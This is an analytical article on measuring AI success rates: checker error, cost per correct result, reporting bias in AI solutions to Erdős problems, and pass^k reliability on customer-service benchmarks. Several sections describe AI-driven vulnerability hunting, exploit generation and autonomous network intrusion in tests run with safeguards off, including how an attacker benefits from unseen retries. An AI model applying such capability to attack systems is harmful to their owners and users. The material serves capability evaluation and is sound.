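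Stopping early helps because tasks differ in difficulty, even though each attempt at a given task has the same chance of success. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. The chance that it is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not.

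Stroebl and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to proof checkers, because they never accept an incorrect proof. With f = 0, a checker that rejects some correct results only makes the search longer, but those rejections matter when attempts are few. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard marking program for school mathematics that looks for the words "The answer is" and marks many correct solutions wrong because they end with different wording.

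### Later work on imperfect checkers

Later work supports the limit, though its size depends heavily on the checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula as an exact "precision ceiling" and tests it on public data from 26 models and several kinds of checker. It also finds that f is higher for stronger models, which seems at first to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes.

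Both results can be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a strong model's programs are correct 90% of the time and the checker accepts 31% of its wrong ones, while a weak model's programs are correct 10% of the time and the checker accepts 1.5% of its wrong ones. An accepted program is then correct 97% of the time for the strong model and 88% for the weak one. Anyone who switches to a better model has to measure the checker again, because a test suite that caught nearly all of the old model's errors may miss many of the new one's.

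Adding more AI judges doesn't always catch more errors, because the judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one judgement with the majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change improved the results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

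When an agent gets only one attempt, adding a checker can also lower its success rate. One software agent in Iyengar's data fixed 32.5% of reported problems with a single attempt. Submitting its repair only if an AI judge approved lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs.

Other papers try to predict or improve how much a checker helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired each of 12 solver models with each of 12 checker models and let the solver retry up to ten times until the checker accepted. One round of checking predicted fairly well which pairs would gain most from retrying, so a team can find out whether its checker is good enough without running many retries. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that AI checkers improve when they use finer scores, repeat their evaluations and judge separate criteria one at a time, and that this leads directly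 to better choices among many attempts. Lowering f raises the ceiling, but neither result removes it.

### Cost per usable result

Even a perfect checker costs money or time. If someone checks every attempt, the average cost of one correct result is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

If an attempt costs $1 and checking it costs $5, a correct result costs $300 at p = 0.02 and $6.67 at p = 0.9. Checking accounts for $250 of the $300. Halving the price of the model would save only $25, while cutting the price of each check to one cent would reduce the total to about $50.

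A cheap, imperfect filter keeps most of that saving if a person checks the results it accepts. Suppose the filter costs almost nothing and accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. Fifty attempts at p = 0.02 still cost $50 and produce one correct result on average, but the person now reads about three and a half results instead of 50, so the total is roughly $67. Without the person's check, 71% of the results the user received would be wrong.

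In Heelan's smaller experiment, most of o3's runs ended in "no bug" and left no report to read. This made the results much less work to search, but each of those runs was also a missed chance to find the bug. Checking the remaining 36 reports required someone who knew the Linux kernel.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic carried out a far larger search in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first released only to selected companies and software developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each run started a copy of the model in a container, an isolated computing environment, with a program and its source code. The prompt was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its ideas before reporting a flaw or concluding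 that there was none.

One target was OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

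The warning matters because people are more likely to quote the $50 figure. At an average of just under $20 a run, $50 pays for two or three runs, which would very probably have missed the flaw. The $20,000 also paid for the other findings, so it isn't quite the price of one flaw. If there were 40 findings in all, an even split would put the cost at about $500 each. The findings weren't equally valuable, so any single price is somewhat arbitrary, but it should include the cost of the search.

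One success in a thousand runs doesn't mean that p was 0.1% either, because in most runs the model was concentrating on a file that didn't contain this flaw. Heelan sent an identical request every time, but Anthropic's researchers told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file so that they wouldn't keep finding the same flaw. They started with the files that the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. A hundred runs on the right file might have found this one once or 90 times.

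An automatic crash detector called AddressSanitizer made the search practical. It adds checks to a program that stop it and report an error as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. When a model reports a flaw of this type, it can also produce an input to trigger it, and the detector shows whether the error really occurs, regardless of the model's confidence. This brings f close to zero for memory errors, and the checking takes almost no effort.

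Anthropic had earlier reported 112 flaws that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in the web browser Firefox, and all of them were real. Several hundred runs of Mythos Preview on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and had produced no false alarms by the time of writing. Heelan had to pick through dozens of reports because o3 had no way to run the code.

A crash detector, though, misses flaws that cause no memory error, such as a program letting in a user with the wrong password, and it doesn't distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones. Anthropic's researchers used another copy of the model to filter out unimportant findings, then paid security professionals to review the most serious reports before sending them on. The professionals gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. Human work remained the bottleneck. When Carlini and colleagues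 published, the developers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

### When a low rate becomes a high one

After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Anthropic tested this step on flaws in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more attempts. If both models made the same number of attempts, the success rate rose about ninetyfold.

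Only a month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That was a fair description of a model that succeeded less than 1% of the time, and anyone who wanted a working exploit from a single attempt could have ignored the model. But the two successes showed that the model could do the task, though not how fast the success rate would rise. A forecast based only on the average rate would have missed how close the next model was.

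### When one success is enough

A more immediate reason to count a rare success when assessing danger is that an attacker can retry. At p = 0.02 and $20 an attempt, the 149 attempts needed for a 95% chance of success cost about $3,000. An attacker searching published source code can make them all without anyone seeing the failures. A user who asks the model once whether some code is safe, and acts on the answer, needs the per-attempt rate, so the same model can be useless to that user even if it is dangerous in an attacker's hands.

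Security evaluators therefore often report whether a model has succeeded at all. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. Three successes were enough to count the simulation as solved. With only ten attempts each, the improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be luck.

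*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of a separate set of 22 smaller challenges at least once, a figure closer to pass@k.

By December 2026 the distinction had mostly disappeared on the institute's hardest test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network was better defended than earlier ones and, unlike them, had no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical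 fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that rate is high.

The most quoted result was the best run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with that run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The same model's median was 15.4 hours and $168, which is a better guide to what the next run would take. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429.

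The success rates depend on the test conditions as much as on the models. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public versions will do. The network had automated defences, but no security staff monitored it. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave them more initial access than the institute had intended, though no passwords. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

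The lack of security staff also affects the argument about retrying, because on a live network a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the route the next attempt would have used. Attempts are then no longer independent, and an attacker with p = 0.02 may never get to make 149 of them. Since the first attempt may be the only one, a high success rate per attempt is much more dangerous here than a low one.

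Failures call for the same caution when judging how dangerous a model is. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken in with more time, more computing power or different prompts. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who could retry freely would need only about ten more attempts for a 95% chance of getting in.

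## AI solutions to Erdős problems: announced successes and unreported failures

Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every logical step, whereas security researchers have no such perfect checker. For anyone who just wants the theorem, the only loss from failed attempts is therefore their cost. But someone who wants to give the same model another problem needs to know how often it succeeds, and for most of 2026 the people announcing AI proofs said little about failed attempts.

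### From Christmas 2025 to the summer of 2026

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems, many of them about whole numbers, networks or arrangements of points, and offered cash prizes for some. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. A few of the problems are central to their fields, while others are side remarks that hardly anyone ever tried to settle.

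Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price also had fresh copies of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeated this process until a solution seemed correct.

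On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem #333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January Barreto and a collaborator had a solution to #728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. A reader who heard only about #728 would learn that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved it, but not how many other problems in those batches it had failed to solve.

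AI companies then moved on to harder problems. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many. After verifying the proof, the company measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. Those measurements are good evidence about the unit distance problem, but not about the rest of the collection.

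Ten more results, on problems in mathematics and computer science, followed in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026), who took this as the cost of each solution, noted that there was no information on how many problems had used as much money without a result. Whether the figure is for each solution or for all ten, it leaves out the failed attempts, as does the $50 figure for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the denominator "the missing number" and reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI had acknowledged that the company tried other major problems and failed.

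The solutions are real. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof that AI can make major contributions to research mathematics, and later results have strengthened that case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. It is still uncertain what a published solution implies about whether the next attempt will succeed.

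### A success rate of one or two percent

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a regular on Bloom's website, praised the early solutions but warned against reading too much into them. When Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281 in January 2026, Tao called it perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving an open problem. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, he also pointed out that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones go viral.

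Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, including the failed ones. The success rate in the database was one to two percent, and the successes were mostly on the easier problems.

Tao separately estimated that the AI tools of the time could solve one to two percent of the open problems with little human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The database recorded a similar figure, but as a share of attempts rather than of problems. The two would match if people tried all the problems equally often and the models always solved the easy ones and never the rest. The clustering suggests that this was at least partly true. With about 700 problems then listed as open, Tao's estimate comes to between seven and 14 problems. Someone might well have solved one of those on the first try but might have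 tried any of the others 50 times without success.

Tao also cautioned that a problem open for 50 years had not necessarily resisted 50 years of effort, since nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. He added that several "solved" problems, like #333, turned out to have published solutions already.

A few teams did report everything they tried. In January 2026 researchers led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures marked as open on Bloom's site, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

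AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs to search for mathematical objects, appears to have a much better record. Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems, most of which already had good partial answers. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. But Tao described the record of AI models in general as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

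### What one announcement is worth as evidence

Suppose 10,000 people each give a model the same open problem once, and everyone who succeeds posts the proof. About 200 people post if the model's success rate per attempt is 2%, and about 5,000 if it is 50%. A reader who comes across one post would almost certainly have come across one in either case, so the post is almost no evidence of which rate is right.

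If the reader chooses one attempt before anyone knows its outcome, the chance that it succeeds is 50% at p = 0.5 and 2% at p = 0.02. A success is therefore 25 times as likely at the higher rate. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should be about 96% confident in the higher one after seeing the attempt succeed.

Most real announcements fall somewhere between these cases, and their value drops quickly as the number of hidden attempts grows:

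| People who tried | Chance of at least one post, p = 0.02 | Chance of at least one post, p = 0.5 | A post favours 0.5 by | Confidence in 0.5, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 99.9% | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| 50 | 63.6% | nearly 100% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 86.7% | nearly 100% | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

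The post is strong evidence against extremely low success rates. If the rate were one in a million, 10,000 attempts would produce a post only 1% of the time. Above about one in 3,000, at least one post is close to certain, so a reader can't tell from the post whether the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

Readers can't work out the success rate from the number of posts unless they also know how many people tried. Two hundred posts could come from 10,000 people at a 2% success rate or from 400 people at 50%. The number of attempts stays unknown because people publish successes more often than failures, which is called reporting bias.

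A reader with access to the model can get better evidence than the post, whether the model succeeds or fails, by choosing a problem and having the model try it once. A success shifts the odds by a factor of 25, as above, and a failure shifts them by a factor of about 2 in the other direction (0.98 divided by 0.5).

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Epoch AI did this on a larger scale. Its benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, published on 1 September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures, all open in August. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 unsolved problems, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom admits that the choice was personal (seven of the problems concern a single type of number set), but he made it before there were any results.

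Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and a model has to prove it or its negation. A separate program checks that the model has proved the exact statement without adding assumptions. The model works alone, without internet access, but has mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends when it succeeds or has used $300 of computing or 72 hours of working time.

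Epoch AI ran five models on the 68 conjectures: a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, a score of 3%, and the other four resolved none. One of the two was #126, which concerns the prime numbers that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős had asked whether the number of such primes must grow faster than the logarithm of n, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. The model also disproved #74, which concerns whether a network that is very nearly two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours. The two solutions cost $247 and $218 and took about 16 hours each.

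Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per resolved problem, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Unlike OpenAI's August figure, this estimate includes the cost of failed attempts.

The score also depends on the spending limit for each attempt. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI tracked spending using another model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. In another attempt, the model disproved a third conjecture before its tracked spending reached the limit, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it cost more than $300. Including it would have raised the score to 4.4%.

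Requiring Lean proofs probably makes the models look weaker at mathematics than they are. The original disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures but run out of money while formalising it.

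The table of scores alone also doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other models, and it took repeated attempts to settle that question. If all five models were equally likely to solve #74 and #126, and exactly one model solved each problem, the same model would solve both about one time in five.

### The same problems again

Epoch AI made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, less systematically, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all of them, the benchmark run included, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The last column below gives an exact 95% confidence interval for p, treating the attempts at each conjecture as alike:

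| Conjecture | Result | Resolved in | Cost of each resolution | Range for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | 54–100% |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40–100% |
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7–93% |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1–91% |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1–91% |

GPT-6 Astra solves two of the problems nearly every time, which the 3% score did not show. If the chance of success were 3% for every conjecture, the chance of resolving #74 in all six attempts would be less than one in a billion. Most of the variation in success is between tasks, as it was for GPT-6 Astra on office work.

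The average cost of $10,000 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of resolving any one conjecture. Every attempt at #74 and #126 succeeded, at average costs of $159 and $211. For most of the others, spending $10,000 would probably not have produced a resolution. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures.

Randomness still affected which argument the model used to reach the same result on a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of #126 also contain three.

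The results for the other three conjectures, #1, #548 and #571, are harder to interpret because every resolution cost more than $300. At the benchmark's own budget, p may be much lower than the observed success rates. Erdős called #1, which dates from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how large the numbers in a set must be if no two subsets have the same sum. The model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjectured answer in two of four attempts.

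The fractions are also too high on average, because the table includes a conjecture only if at least one attempt succeeded. Dropping one successful attempt for each conjecture is a rough, slightly harsh correction. That leaves 5 of 5 for #74 and 3 of 3 for #126, which are still impressive, but 0 of 2 for both #548 and #571. The model may solve #548 a third of the time, or it may have about a 1% chance on each of several dozen conjectures and have happened to solve two of them. Epoch AI's attempts are too few to distinguish these possibilities, but ten more at #548 would help a lot.

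### What a few failures rule out

Of the 63 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never resolved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all. So few failures on a conjecture are weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

A series of n independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives:

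p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were higher than this, n failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |

After a long run of n failures and no successes, the upper bound on the model's success rate is close to 3/n. After two failures, its success rate on a conjecture could still be anywhere from zero to three in four. After five, it could still be nearly one in two. Lowering the bound to 2% for a single conjecture takes 149 failures, which would cost about $45,000 at $300 an attempt. Doing this for all 56 conjectures would cost around $2.5 million.

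Pooling the failures gives a tighter bound. For 172 failures and no successes, the same formula gives 1.7% as the highest plausible average success rate. This bound holds even though the conjectures differ in difficulty, because for a given average, differences in p only make an unbroken run of failures less likely. The pooled result also limits how many of the 56 conjectures could have a high success rate. If two of them had a success rate of 50% and three attempts each, the chance of every attempt on both failing would be 1.6%. One such conjecture could easily have been missed, since all three attempts would fail one time in eight.

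If a mathematician picks one of the 56 at random and runs GPT-6 Astra on it once more, the chance of success is therefore probably no more than about 2%. But two failures on a particular conjecture don't show that the model can't solve it.

Other systems soon solved some of these conjectures. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, including the five above. At least five of the other 12 solved conjectures must be among the 56 with repeated failures, since only seven other conjectures remained. Epoch AI credits many of the solutions to a single release by OpenAI, which used a different, unreleased model. The failures had measured how GPT-6 Astra performed with a particular budget and set-up, not how hard the problems were for AI in general.

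### When the number of problems tried is public

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The May and August announcements did not include the number of problems attempted. These figures give a success rate of about 9.3%, or roughly ten failures for each success.

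The model also seems to have needed little help. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the model attempted each of the 4,000 problems once, 9.3% is close to its pass@1. The rate for complete solutions must be lower, because the 372 results include some that make substantial progress on a problem without solving it, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes.

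This model's 9.3% success rate is about three times GPT-6 Astra's 3%, which does not show that it is three times as good. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their difficulty, Epoch AI required a finished Lean proof within a fixed budget, and partial progress did not count.

The 9.3% rate also doesn't show whether a second pass through the 4,000 problems would produce the same 372 results or many new ones. OpenAI could find out by running some of the problems again, as it did for the unit distance problem. Outsiders can't do this until OpenAI releases the model, which it says it is working towards. A committee of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, but OpenAI declined.

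GPT-6 Astra's success rate depended heavily on the choice of problems. It resolved 3% of Bloom's conjectures but did much better on another test. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems in October, each with a known human proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised solutions, and wrong answers lost points to encourage systems to give no answer instead. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten correctly for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system that uses GPT-6 Astra with much more computing, got nine right for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one of the five systems, but a mathematician who had picked one system beforehand would have got anywhere from zero to nine correct answers.

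## Customer-service agents and easy questions: requiring every attempt to succeed

An airline needs its customer-service agent to succeed on every attempt, because each attempt is a conversation with a different passenger, and a failed one may leave somebody on the wrong flight. A mathematician, by contrast, can discard 49 failed proofs and keep the fiftieth. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench and its measure, pass^k, for customer service and similar work.

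### A simulated customer and a database

In each τ-bench task, an agent serves one customer of an online shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. The agent must follow the company's policy and uses software tools to look up and change orders or bookings. *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that some tasks also require the customer's confirmation.

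When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The agent can word its replies however it likes, but the attempt fails if it promises a refund and never issues it. This check is fast and needs no human judgement, but on its own it would miss an agent that read one customer's address out to another, because that changes no record.

In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded on 61.2% of the shop tasks with a single attempt. Its pass^8, the probability of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%.

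### Estimating pass^k

The estimator for pass^k works like the one for pass@k, except that it counts the groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If c of a model's n attempts at a task succeed, C(c, k) of the C(n, k) possible groups qualify, so the estimate for the task is:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If c is smaller than k, the estimate is zero, so when k equals n the benchmark's score is the share of tasks the agent completed on every attempt. For a task with six successes in eight attempts, the estimated pass^2 is C(6, 2) / C(8, 2) = 15/28, or 53.6%.

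Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56.3%. This shortcut is too high on average, and the error grows quickly with k. If a task's true success rate is 50%, its true pass^8 is 0.4%. An evaluator who makes eight attempts and raises the observed rate to the eighth power will get 3.2% on average, about eight times the true value. This happens because an occasional lucky series with six or seven successes raises the average far more than an unlucky series lowers it.

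### Why GPT-4o did better than its average suggests

If GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would be 0.612^8, or 2.0%. The actual figure was far higher because the tasks varied in difficulty, as Yao and colleagues found by comparing success rates for each task. An easy task counts almost fully toward pass^8, while a task with a success rate of one half adds almost nothing.

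Three imaginary models show how much room a single average leaves:

| Success rates across tasks | pass@1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2% on every task | 61.2% | 2.0% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 51.5% on the rest | 61.2% | 20.4% |
| 100% on 61.2% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 61.2% | 61.2% |

The first and last rows show the limits for any model with a pass@1 of 61.2%: its pass^8 must lie between 2.0% and 61.2%. GPT-4o's result was well below the upper limit, so many of its successes came from tasks that it sometimes failed. If it handled a randomly chosen request correctly once, the chance that it would also get the next seven attempts at that request right was below 41% (25% divided by 61.2%).

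A successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for a telecoms company. According to *MUA-RL*, the customer in these tasks also has tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair instead of doing it alone. Steel.dev's leaderboard, *tau bench*, lists single-attempt scores between 63% and 70% for several models from around the start of 2026, including 69.9% for GPT-5.2 and 65.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 61.2%, because some cover the airline and telecoms tasks too, and the developers used different test set-ups.

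Such scores don't show how dependable these models are, because a pass@1 of 70% is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 6% to 70%.

### Two years of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, looked for a trend over 24 months of model releases. The preprint covered 14 models. The version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

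Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 because another team had found errors in the other 24. The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
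|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Five identical runs per task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, tools that failed at random |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
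| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how seriously | A language model read the record of each run |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers kept safety separate because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier.

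The comparison between the two trends is weaker than it looks. Accuracy and the reliability score are on different scales, so a ten-point rise in one isn't equivalent to a ten-point rise in the other. Most models already handled failing tools and changed data formats well, which left those parts of the score little room to improve. And with only 26 airline tasks, a change on a single task moves accuracy by almost four points. It seems safer to conclude only that even the newest models in the study often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another.

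### The outcome-consistency formula

The measure closest to pass^k in this study is outcome consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. The original formula, given in Princeton's *Methodology*, had a mistake. It divided the variance of a task's results over K runs by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1.

The problem is that when each run either succeeds or fails, the success rate determines the sample variance in the formula, which always equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). Whenever a task has both successes and failures, the ratio is therefore K/(K − 1), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With five runs the ratio is 1.25, so the task's consistency is −0.25, which the formula raises to zero. If all the runs agree, the variance is zero and the task scores 1. The original measure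 was therefore the share of tasks on which every run had the same result.

The conference version instead divides by 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have. The score for a task then simplifies to (2p̂ − 1)², and the overall score is the average over tasks. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to the acknowledgements.

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
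|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The original version still has a clear meaning, though not the intended one. The corrected version distinguishes a task that fails once in five runs from one that fails twice, but it gives slightly high scores when there are few attempts. A task with a true success rate of exactly 50% should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because the observed rate can never be exactly one half.

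Both versions treat success and failure alike, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. The researchers intended this because they wanted measures that don't depend on capability, but it means that an agent can become much more useful without its outcome consistency changing. For example, if an agent's success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80%, its true outcome consistency stays at 0.36, although its pass^8 rises from practically zero to 17%.

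The study also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Consistent failure may also help explain the finding, since a small model that always fails the hard tasks would score well on consistency even though its pass^k on those tasks would be zero.

### Predicting its own failures

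An inconsistent agent would do less harm if its confidence ratings identified its likely failures, because its owner could then send those cases to a person. The Princeton study measured this ability in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it gives a confidence rating of 80%. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

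An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its successes and failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and rates its confidence at 70% every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 50%, no better than a coin toss. The owner can learn from these ratings that three in ten results are wrong, but can't use them to identify the wrong ones.

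Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Weak discrimination is probably the more serious problem for a company deciding which conversations its staff should check.

The models also looked better calibrated on the cleaned-up set of airline tasks. On a faulty task, an agent could act correctly, with justified confidence, and still count as overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

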